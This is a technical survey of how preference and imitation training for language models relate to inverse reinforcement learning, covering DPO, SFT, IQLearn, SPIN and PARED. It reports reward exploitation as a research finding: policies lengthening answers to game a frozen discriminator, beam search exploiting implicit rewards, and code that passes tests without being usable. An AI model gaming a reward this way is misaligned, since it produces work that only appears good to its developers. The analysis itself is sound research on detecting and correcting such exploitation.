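The implicit rewards in each response sum to 0.95 less than its true reward, so the differences between responses are correct. An A in first place has a positive implicit reward even if a B follows, because starting with A keeps the valuable response possible. People judged only complete responses, but the optimal policy's probabilities divide the credit among the words.

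To see whether this happens in practice, Rafailov and colleagues trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on comparisons of Reddit summaries. In one post, the writer had been offered 38k for an entry-level job and wondered whether to negotiate. The researchers changed the summary to describe an offer of 250k and a management position. The implicit reward changed for the altered words and stayed much the same for the others. This example does not measure how often the method finds errors.

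They also reasoned that if probabilities encode reward, searching for more probable summaries should find better ones. Beam search does this by keeping several of the most probable partial texts at each step. Keeping five raised the model's win rate against human-preferred summaries by 10 to 15 percent, with GPT-4 as the judge. Keeping more than five made the summaries much longer and lowered the win rate, much as happens when a policy exploits a reward model.

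The theory also explains why even the preferred responses often become less probable during DPO training. The implicit reward, averaged over the reference model's own responses, starts at zero and must fall as the policy moves away from the reference model. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the preferred responses first, so it typically writes those responses. They then lose probability during DPO, though less than the rejected responses do, so a negative implicit reward does not indicate that a response is bad.

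Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, had reached a related result for robots at about the same time as DPO. Preference-based reinforcement learning can involve up to four networks: a reward model, one or two networks that estimate Q-values, and the policy. Errors in the reward model spread to the rest. Hejna and Sadigh removed the reward model, because for any given policy the reward follows from the Q-values:

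r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ × (average value of the next state).

Their algorithm adjusts the Q-values until the rewards they imply explain the comparisons, while a standard reinforcement learning method keeps improving the policy. Adding 1 to every reward does not affect a comparison between clips of equal length, but with a discount factor γ of 0.9 it adds 10 to every Q-value. The Q-values could therefore grow without limit, so the algorithm penalizes large rewards. On benchmarks with real human comparisons, it was competitive with methods that used much more complex reward models, and its results varied less from run to run. If the whole response counts as a single action, the algorithm reduces to DPO.

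Work on IRL with demonstrations gave preference learning the formula for recovering r from Q. But Hejna and Sadigh thought comparisons were different enough from optimal demonstrations to need a very different approach.

The word-level theory applies to any language model, whether or not the model has learned from preferences. Any set of logits is optimal for some reward function, although the 2024 paper notes that this function may not be smooth or well behaved. Even a network with random weights has such a function. Armstrong and Mindermann's degenerate "rational" planner relies on the same freedom to choose a reward that fits whatever the person does. A DPO model's implicit reward is therefore meaningful only because training fitted it to people's judgments.

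### Rewards in models that only copied text

Supervised fine-tuning also fits a model to human choices, namely the choice of each next word in a demonstration. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, proved that SFT is a special case of inverse Q-learning, a form of IRL. In maximum-entropy IRL, the log probability of a demonstration is its total reward minus log Z. For text, with no discounting and β set to 1, the reward for a token is Q(s, a) − V(s′), and log Z is the value of the prompt. Adding up the rewards and subtracting the value of the prompt matches each Q-value with the value of its own state:

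log P(response) = Σ [Q(s, a) − V(s)] = Σ log π(a|s).

The right-hand side is exactly what SFT maximizes.

This is correct, but it depends on letting the reward be any function of the text. Zeng and colleagues describe IRL as SFT with one added constraint, that the policy must be optimal for some reward in a chosen class. If the class includes every possible reward, every policy satisfies the constraint, so it has no effect. IRL can differ from SFT only when the reward model is more limited than the policy. Swamy and colleagues relied on the same condition to explain why RLHF beats offline training.

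Li and colleagues extracted a usable reward signal. A token's log probability is never positive, so a reward based on log probabilities alone would favour short answers. To correct for this, they subtracted the log probability that the same model had given the token halfway through fine-tuning. In one test, they altered a worked solution about overtime pay so that it multiplied by 2.2 instead of 1.2, and the reward was low at the wrong digit. Further training with this reward improved all four models they tried.

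The formula for π* suggests how a reward that came from the model and its own training data could have led to the improvement. If a penalty with β = 1 keeps the policy close to the finished SFT model, a response whose probability rose from 1 to 2 percent in the second half of fine-tuning will move towards 4 percent, before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one. Training on the reward thus continues the changes that fine-tuning was already making. This may well help, but it adds no new evidence about what people want.

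Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, reached a similar conclusion by another route. They started from the goal of matching an expert's behaviour while staying close to the reference model. For one measure of mismatch, they obtained the SFT objective, with an implicit reward of the same form as in DPO. In the derivation, the penalty for leaving the reference model becomes a constant, so it doesn't keep SFT close to that model. They compensated with smaller training steps, which in the best case raised the win rate on an instruction-following test from 15.6 to 21.5 percent after a later round of DPO. Smaller steps can help for many reasons, so the result only weakly supports the theory.

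Other papers apply the argument to pretraining. The survey *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025) reports a finding that any model trained to predict the next token contains a powerful general-purpose reward model. *LC-ERD* (2026) repeats the proof that logits are Q-values and concludes that pretraining creates a reward for the logical consistency of the data. The proof does not support that conclusion, because the recovered reward is high for whatever text is common in the data, whether or not it is logically consistent.

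The DPO paper gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. Developers may want a model to know about the misconception, but they do not want it to assert the misconception half the time. If the training text is evenly divided, next-word training gives the true and false answers the same reward. If 80 percent of the text repeats the misconception, the false answer gets the higher reward, by ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. Next-word training lacks the error model that Christiano considered central to IRL, so it treats a common mistake as something people want.

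Some of the practical success may also come from preferences. Li and colleagues note that concurrent work often extracted its rewards from models already tuned to follow instructions, and such tuning frequently includes preference comparisons. They started from models that had only been pretrained, but other language models generated many of their demonstrations, and the developers of those models may have used preference training.

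### Recovering a reward from a trained model

Researchers can also apply IRL to a model that has already been trained with RLHF. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) treated such a model as the expert and tried to recover the reward behind its behaviour. They used two small models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, and a known reward that penalized toxic text. They took non-toxic outputs from the trained model as demonstrations and toxic outputs from the original model as bad examples, then trained a single linear layer on top of the frozen original network to score the demonstrations higher.

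The recovered reward classified sentences as toxic or non-toxic with 84.15 percent accuracy for the smaller model and 88.52 percent for the larger one, although the abstract gives "up to 85%". When the original RLHF had gone badly, accuracy for the smaller model was about 50 percent, no better than guessing.

They also used the recovered rewards to train the models afresh. The table gives the probability of toxic text on a standard set of prompts:

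| Model | After SFT only | After RLHF with the original reward | After RLHF with the recovered reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters | 12.4% | 6.7% | 6.2% |
| 410 million parameters | 23.7% | 22.2% | 22.3% |

The recovered reward worked as well as the original for the smaller model. The larger model is a poor test because even the original reward hardly changed its behaviour.

The researchers had sorted the examples by toxicity, which an outside auditor would not have done for them. The linear layer could therefore have learned to detect toxicity from the sorting, even if the trained model's behaviour had revealed little about its reward. For an unfamiliar model, the researchers advise choosing prompts that bring out the property of interest. This can test for a suspected goal but is unlikely to uncover one that nobody suspects.

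The old ambiguity of IRL also returned. Training for 60 passes produced 60 different reward models. Eight of them classified about equally well, but some mainly punished toxic text and others mainly rewarded harmless text. Joselowitz and colleagues regard this variety as a strength because developers can pick the version that suits them. It is a drawback for auditing, because an auditor cannot tell from the behaviour which of these rewards produced it.

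### More than a new label?

One can fairly object that calling preference training IRL only relabels it. If every policy is optimal for some reward, and any human choice counts as evidence of a reward, the term excludes nothing. The objection seems largely right about what happened in 2017, since comparisons would have been just as useful for backflips under any other name. It applies less to the mathematics, which produced an algorithm that many developers now use, showed how credit for a whole answer can reach single words, and explained why preferred answers become less probable during training.

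*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) surveys the field from the IRL point of view. It describes text generation as a Markov decision process without a reward function, so developers have to construct one from human data. But its table of problem settings lists inverse and preference-based reinforcement learning in separate rows. In both settings, the learner can practise in its environment and has to learn the reward. They differ only in the data, which is recorded behaviour for IRL and preferences for preference-based reinforcement learning. T-REX is in the preference-based row with RLHF and DPO, although its inventors call it IRL.

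Seeing preference training as IRL is most useful as a warning, because the difficulties carry over. The reward still depends on a model of the person, and that model can be wrong in ways that more data will not fix. Zeng and colleagues give the example of three raters who each rank three answers consistently, but in different orders:

| Rater | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Answer 3 | Answer 1 | Answer 2 |
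| 2 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 1 |
| 3 | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |

If two out of three raters prefer answer 1 to answer 2, two out of three prefer 2 to 3, and two out of three prefer 3 to 1, no reward function can reproduce the cycle. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three answers the same reward and predicts an even split. Demonstrations would also lead to equal rewards, which would fit the data perfectly because each rater would write a different favourite. With comparisons, a developer can at least see that the predicted 50 percent does not match the observed 67 percent.

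Other parts of IRL do not carry over to preference training. A demonstration is evidence of what the demonstrator was trying to achieve. A contractor who compares two summaries is trying to earn a wage, and the choice is evidence of which summary better meets the instructions, as the contractor understands them. This suits a company building a product and avoids the problem of a robot that watches a person make coffee and learns to make it for itself, but it gives up the hope of learning what people want without asking them.

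Comparisons cover only the questions someone has thought of and shown a person two answers to. Language models do learn from a vast amount of unprompted human behaviour, the text used for pretraining, but next-word prediction does not separate the writers' goals from their mistakes.

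## Learning rewards from demonstrations in language models

From 2024 onwards, several groups went back to inferring rewards from demonstrations, this time for language models. Conditions for IRL had become much better. The policy could already write fluent text, developers were already collecting large sets of demonstrations for SFT, and software written for RLHF could optimize any reward. If IRL had fallen behind mainly because of slow reinforcement learning and unstable adversarial training, it should have done better here.

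### Contrast, optimize, repeat

Most of the new methods follow the same procedure. The model answers prompts that have demonstrations. A program compares these answers with the demonstrations and turns the differences into a reward, often with a discriminator, so people don't have to compare or rate anything. Training then raises the model's expected reward, usually with a penalty for diverging from the reference model, and the model writes new answers for the next round.

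Suppose that 80 percent of the demonstrated answers to a prompt are formal and 20 percent are chatty, while the model writes each kind half the time. A reward learned by contrasting the demonstrations with the model's answers would ideally be ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.47 for formal answers and ln(0.2/0.5) = −0.92 for chatty ones. The best policy under the penalty multiplies each old probability by exp(r/β), where r is the reward and β is the penalty's strength, and then rescales. With β = 1, the model matches the demonstrations after one round. With a weaker penalty, β = 0.5, it overshoots and writes formal answers 94 percent of the time. Relearning the reward at that point gives formal answers −0.16 and chatty ones 1.22, which pulls the model back, but keeping the first reward leaves the overshoot uncorrected.

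The procedure and SFT both train the model to match the demonstrators' own mix of answers, so with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the two would give the same result. Any advantage over SFT must therefore come from using limited data better, for example because good answers are easier to recognize than to write, or because the model trains on its own text.

### Why a simple discriminator goes wrong

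Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *Inverse-RLignment*, called their approach alignment from demonstrations. They took prompts from Anthropic's public collection of comparisons and had GPT-4 write the demonstrations. They used 25,600 of these to make GPT-2 less harmful and 42,700 to make Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma more helpful.

The obvious discriminator, one trained to separate GPT-4's answers from the model's, can succeed by detecting the verbs and formatting GPT-4 tends to use, much as a discriminator for video games can succeed by counting objects. The policy then earns reward for copying those habits. Sun and van der Schaar expected the problem to get worse after SFT, because the remaining differences between the two sets of answers have less to do with quality.

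Their solution is to train the model on the demonstrations with SFT, then train a discriminator to distinguish the SFT model's answers, rather than the demonstrations themselves, from the original model's answers. Both sets of answers come from versions of the same network, so they share most of its tendencies.

In the ideal case, the discriminator's score for an answer y is ln[π_SFT(y)/π_init(y)], where π_SFT(y) and π_init(y) are the probabilities of y under the SFT model and the initial model. This is the SFT model's implicit reward with β set to 1. It is higher for answers that SFT made more likely, and it contains no information about the demonstrator that SFT has not already learned.

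Sun and van der Schaar did not use this reward for reinforcement learning. They had the SFT model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. They did the same with a reward model trained on the comparisons in Anthropic's collection. GPT-4 then judged the results, and the remaining cases were ties:

| Contest | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration reward against SFT alone | Won 67.7%, lost 17.6% | Won 93.2%, lost 2.9% |
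| Comparison reward against SFT alone | Won 48.6%, lost 25.4% | Won 94.3%, lost 2.1% |
| Demonstration reward against comparison reward | Won 42.2%, lost 22.7% | Won 31.8%, lost 38.3% |

The reward learned from demonstrations did better on harmlessness, and the reward learned from human comparisons did somewhat better on helpfulness. This is one of the few tests of demonstrations against human comparisons, but its setup favoured demonstrations in two ways. GPT-4 was the judge and had also written the demonstrations. The demonstration reward had also trained on answers from the SFT model, whose answers it later had to rank, while the human comparisons covered answers from other models.

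### Training without a separate discriminator

*Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024) tested whether adversarial training had become easier by applying GAIL to T5 models of up to 3 billion parameters and to a version of Google's PaLM 2. GAIL worked on T5 only when training started from an SFT model, and it remained very hard to stabilize on PaLM 2.

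One reason is that a language model controls when its output ends. If the discriminator gives negative rewards, the model learns to stop immediately, and if it gives positive ones, the model often keeps writing until it reaches the length limit. Adding the supervised fine-tuning loss to GAIL's loss helped considerably with news summaries.

Their preferred method, a version of inverse soft Q-learning called IQLearn, has no discriminator. It reads rewards from the model's own logits. For each demonstrated token a that follows the text s and produces the text s′, the loss is

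loss = −log π(a|s) + λ [V(s) + log π(a|s) − γV(s′)]².

The first term is the ordinary SFT loss. In the second, V(s) + log π(a|s) is the Q-value of the token, so the whole bracket is the reward that the logits imply for that token, in rescaled units. The method is therefore SFT plus a penalty on large implied rewards, with strength λ. IRL needs some restriction on the reward to differ from SFT, and this penalty provides it.

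IQLearn's loss is computed from the demonstrations alone, so the model does not have to generate text during training. For the smallest T5 model, a training step took 196 milliseconds, compared with 189 for SFT and 451 for GAIL. Generating a batch of text would have added 443 milliseconds. For the largest model, IQLearn took 31 percent longer than SFT. IQLearn thus avoided most of the computation that had held back early IRL.

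The gains over SFT were modest but fairly consistent. On English-to-German translation, the setting that did best in development raised the test score for overlap with reference translations from 32.3 to 34.6. Performance on summarization and school mathematics also improved, and the T5 models' answers became more varied. SFT overfitted when trained on small sets of news summaries, but IQLearn did not.

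Wulfmeier and colleagues found larger gains with longer texts and smaller datasets, as one would expect if SFT suffers from compounding errors. But letting the model practise on its own text during training made its answers in mathematics more varied and hardly more accurate. They suggested that practice helps less when a model cannot undo a mistake. They illustrated this with a small artificial maze, where practice raised the success rate by over 11 percent when the agent could return to its route after a wrong move, and made much less difference when it could not. This agrees with Swamy and colleagues' argument about summaries.

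They also checked whether the extracted rewards tracked the quality of new answers. The rank correlation with word-overlap scores was 0.64 for summaries and 0.43 for translations, but the correlation with correctness in mathematics was only 0.17. Rewards extracted in the same way from an SFT model had correlations near zero. The rewards from the inverse method therefore contained some information about quality that could help rank answers. They did not test whether people would prefer the highest-ranked answers or whether a policy could exploit the rewards.

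*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) adapted DPO to demonstrations. Its method, SPIN, applies the DPO loss to pairs in which the preferred answer is a demonstration and the rejected answer comes from the previous version of the model, which also serves as the reference model. After each round, the newly trained model generates the next set of rejected answers. Chen and colleagues proved that the procedure reaches its optimum only when the model's answers match the distribution of the demonstrations.

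Chen and colleagues started from a 7-billion-parameter model that had already undergone SFT, and reused 50,000 of its SFT demonstrations. SPIN raised the model's average score on a public set of benchmarks from 58.14 to 63.16, while further SFT on the original data brought no improvement or even lowered the scores. They reported that SPIN matched, and in some tests beat, DPO with 62,000 additional AI comparisons. A later experiment was much less favourable to the idea that demonstrations can fully replace comparisons.

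### One reward from demonstrations and comparisons

In the later experiment, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024, *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*) fitted one reward to both demonstrations and preference comparisons, instead of using demonstrations only for SFT. Each reward update adds a weighted IRL gradient from the demonstrations to the Bradley–Terry gradient from the comparisons. The policy then trains on the updated reward.

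They explained the benefit with an example of two equally good answers. Suppose that 100 demonstrations split evenly between them, while 10 comparisons favour the first by 6 to 4. SFT gives each answer a probability of 0.5. The comparisons imply a reward difference of ln(6/4), so RLHF with β = 1 raises the probability of the first answer to 0.60. It would do the same with ten thousand comparisons split in the same ratio. The joint method pools the demonstrations and comparisons, which gives (50 + 6)/(100 + 10), or 0.51.

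Pooling demonstrations and comparisons makes sense if both are equally reliable evidence of the same reward. But if the demonstrators share a bad habit that raters can recognize, 100 demonstrations will outweigh the ten comparisons that could have corrected it.

Li and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model with each method, and a separate reward model scored the results:

| Data | DPO | SPIN | RLHF | Joint method |
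|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 demonstrations, 5,000 comparisons | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 1.17 |
| 10,000 demonstrations, 10,000 comparisons | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 1.19 |

More comparisons helped RLHF but made little difference to the joint method, which had already used the demonstrations to improve its reward. However, the demonstrations were answers that people had preferred in Anthropic's collection, so they also reflected human comparisons.

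With a 7-billion-parameter model, the average on the public benchmarks rose from 59.5 after SFT to 60.4 with SPIN, 63.2 with DPO and 64.8 with the joint method. SPIN gained less than one point, compared with five in the original experiment, and did clearly worse than DPO, perhaps partly because the starting models differed. On a benchmark for reward models, the joint method's reward model scored 72.6 percent, slightly higher than the 71.2 percent for one trained only on comparisons. The gain came from reasoning questions, with little or no improvement on chat and safety. These results support using demonstrations to train a reward as well as a policy, but they are not evidence that comparisons are unnecessary.

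### Demonstrations for reasoning

Worked solutions are natural demonstrations of reasoning, and developers would like to use them even where no program can check the answer. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal, 2026) describes a method that does this, RARO, which Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov introduced in 2025. RARO trains a policy together with a critic, which receives an expert's answer and the policy's answer and judges them relative to each other. This has the format of a pairwise comparison, except that the training program already knows which answer came from the expert.

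Damani and colleagues introduced VARL in 2026 for tasks that a program can check. A model can pass such a check with output that nobody wants, such as unreadable code that meets its tests. VARL therefore adds a discriminator that compares the policy's outputs with demonstrations, and uses its score as a second gate for outputs that pass the check. In story writing, a discriminator that was given the full text relied on length and made training unstable. Training was more stable when the discriminator was given only a summary of the story's features.

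### PARED

Wiliński and colleagues restricted the discriminator even further. In their method, PARED, the discriminator receives only eight numbers for each answer: helpfulness and harmlessness scores from a 27-billion-parameter language model, the shares of five topics, and the length. A logistic model uses these numbers, their squares and their products to estimate D, the probability that the answer is a demonstration. The reward is log D, so an answer with D = 0.5 gets a reward of −0.69 and one with D = 0.9 gets −0.11.

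With equal numbers of demonstrations and policy answers, the best such discriminator does no better than chance exactly when the averages of all these quantities are the same for both. PARED is therefore quite similar to Abbeel and Ng's 2004 algorithm, which also matched an expert's feature totals, but PARED's policy is a language model.

The main experiment used 4,000 demonstrations by OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which answered each of 2,000 prompts once for adults and once for children. Each audience had its own discriminator, but they shared one policy, an instruction-following version of the 3-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5. During training, the program kept refitting the discriminators to the policy's latest answers.

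Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash compared the trained models with the starting model on 400 prompts for each audience. It judged each pair twice, with the order reversed, and the researchers left out pairs on which it changed its mind. The table gives the share of the remaining pairs that the trained model won:

| Training method | Without SFT first | After SFT |
|---|---|---|
| SFT alone | – | 79.0% |
| DPO, with demonstrations as the preferred answers | 46.9% | 82.0% |
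| Reinforcement learning on the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores | 72.4% | 73.8% |
| PARED | 72.1% | 85.8% |

Applying PARED after SFT improved on SFT alone, but PARED alone was not a substitute for SFT in this test. With only 500 demonstrations, however, SFT alone reached 57.9 percent, PARED alone 64.6 percent and the two together 65.5 percent. This fits the idea that learning a simple standard takes fewer examples than learning a complete policy.

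The benefit of doing SFT first also depended on the data. In another experiment, with different prompts and demonstrations from DeepSeek-V3.2, PARED without SFT had a win rate of 71.7 percent, compared with 66.6 percent for SFT followed by PARED and 56.1 percent for SFT alone.

PARED's 3.8-point lead over DPO is weak evidence that PARED's reward is better. DPO made one pass over fixed pairs of answers, while PARED kept training on new answers, which Swamy and colleagues found can by itself raise a win rate. The 95 percent confidence intervals also overlap, at 78.9 to 84.7 percent for DPO and 83.0 to 88.2 percent for PARED. The lead is no evidence about human comparisons, because nobody had compared the answers in DPO's pairs. The preferred answers were GPT-5.1's demonstrations and the rejected ones were saved answers from the policy, as in the first round of SPIN.

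PARED's reward also did not come from demonstrations alone, because two of its features are quality scores from another model. Without SFT, maximizing the average of those two scores worked as well as PARED. After SFT, maximizing the average lowered the win rate while PARED raised it, so the demonstrations did help determine how the features should count. But this result did not hold for Gemma 3, a 4-billion-parameter model. After SFT on the same demonstrations, the average score produced a win rate of 75.9 percent, compared with 61.8 percent for PARED.

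Better answers did not always resemble the demonstrations more closely. When PARED started from the original Qwen model, the measured distance between the policy's features and those of the demonstrations fell from 0.065 to 0.020. When it started after SFT, the distance rose from 0.008 to 0.024, even though the judge rated the answers better. Imitation therefore does not fully explain PARED's best result.

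One advantage of PARED is that developers can read the discriminator's weights. Wiliński and colleagues used them to diagnose a failure. In one run after SFT, they stopped updating the discriminators, both of which had large positive weights on length. The policy's answers grew from an average of 574 tokens to 1,480, although the demonstrations averaged 532. By the end, a randomly chosen demonstration scored higher than a randomly chosen policy answer only about 8 percent of the time. The win rate was 58.1 percent.

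With continued updates to the discriminators, answers averaged about 650 tokens at the end and the win rate was 85.8 percent. Removing length from the features also worked, with a win rate of 83.7 percent even when the discriminators were frozen. On Atari, the remedy for this kind of exploitation was to keep collecting comparisons from people. PARED's program can update the discriminators without human help because it already has a record of which answers are demonstrations.

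Wiliński and colleagues also used the reward to pick the best of 16 answers from a different model. Given one answer from each model, the discriminators would rank the GPT-5.1 demonstration higher 83 percent of the time for adults and 91 percent for children. Yet the answers they picked beat randomly chosen ones only 58.2 percent of the time. The candidates were often similar, which limited how much selection could help. Distinguishing two models' answers is also a different task from picking the best of one model's answers, as Sun and van der Schaar had warned.

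### When a stronger model gives the demonstrations

At the prices Raghavendra and colleagues used, a stronger model would write 4,000 short demonstrations for about $9. If such a model exists and its developer allows this use, the cost of demonstrations is no longer a good reason to avoid IRL.

Using a stronger model also makes the demonstrations better. Sun and van der Schaar found that SFT on GPT-4's answers helped considerably, while SFT on the answers people had preferred in Anthropic's collection, which were only the better of two from older models, brought almost no improvement. Many SFT datasets also contain answers from a stronger model. Chen and colleagues describe SPIN's demonstrations as human, but ChatGPT generated the dialogues in the dataset.

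These experiments therefore provide little evidence about imperfect human demonstrators. Despite its title, the PARED paper trains models to imitate GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, not people, and both are much stronger than the models they teach. None of the methods models the demonstrator's mistakes. If a discriminator learns that a mistake is typical of the demonstrations, it will reward the mistake just as it rewards a typical strength.

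The demonstrator's good behaviour can itself come from preference comparisons. OpenAI used RLHF to train GPT-4, so a smaller model that imitates GPT-4 benefits indirectly from the comparisons people made to train it. Imitation helps developers who want a small model to behave like a large one, but it doesn't help much with training the strongest model, or with tasks that no existing model does well.

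Sun and van der Schaar's SFT model scored higher on the harmlessness task than GPT-4, which had supplied its demonstrations. But GPT-4 had refused or filtered out some of the harmful test questions, so the score is poor evidence that the smaller model had surpassed its demonstrator at the task.

### The missing test at equal cost

The language models trained in these experiments had at most about 7 billion parameters. Automatic measures or other AI models did nearly all the scoring. Wiliński and colleagues caution that their single judge may favour a certain style or length, and that their confidence intervals do not account for variation between training runs. Larger models may be better at finding features that a discriminator rewards by mistake.

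*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Reward Scaling for LLM Alignment* cites research in which demonstrations with a single response outperformed pairwise preference data. Such results depend heavily on who wrote the demonstrations and which answers people compared. Sun and van der Schaar tested demonstrations from GPT-4 against comparisons of weaker models' answers, while Li and colleagues used both kinds of data in their joint method. Neither experiment used the same budget for demonstrations and comparisons.

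A fair test would compare a reward inferred from human demonstrations with a reward model trained on human comparisons, and have people judge the results. It would spend the same amount on each kind of data and use the same starting model and amount of reinforcement learning. Both methods would also need the same initial supervised fine-tuning, since nearly all the best results here depended on it.
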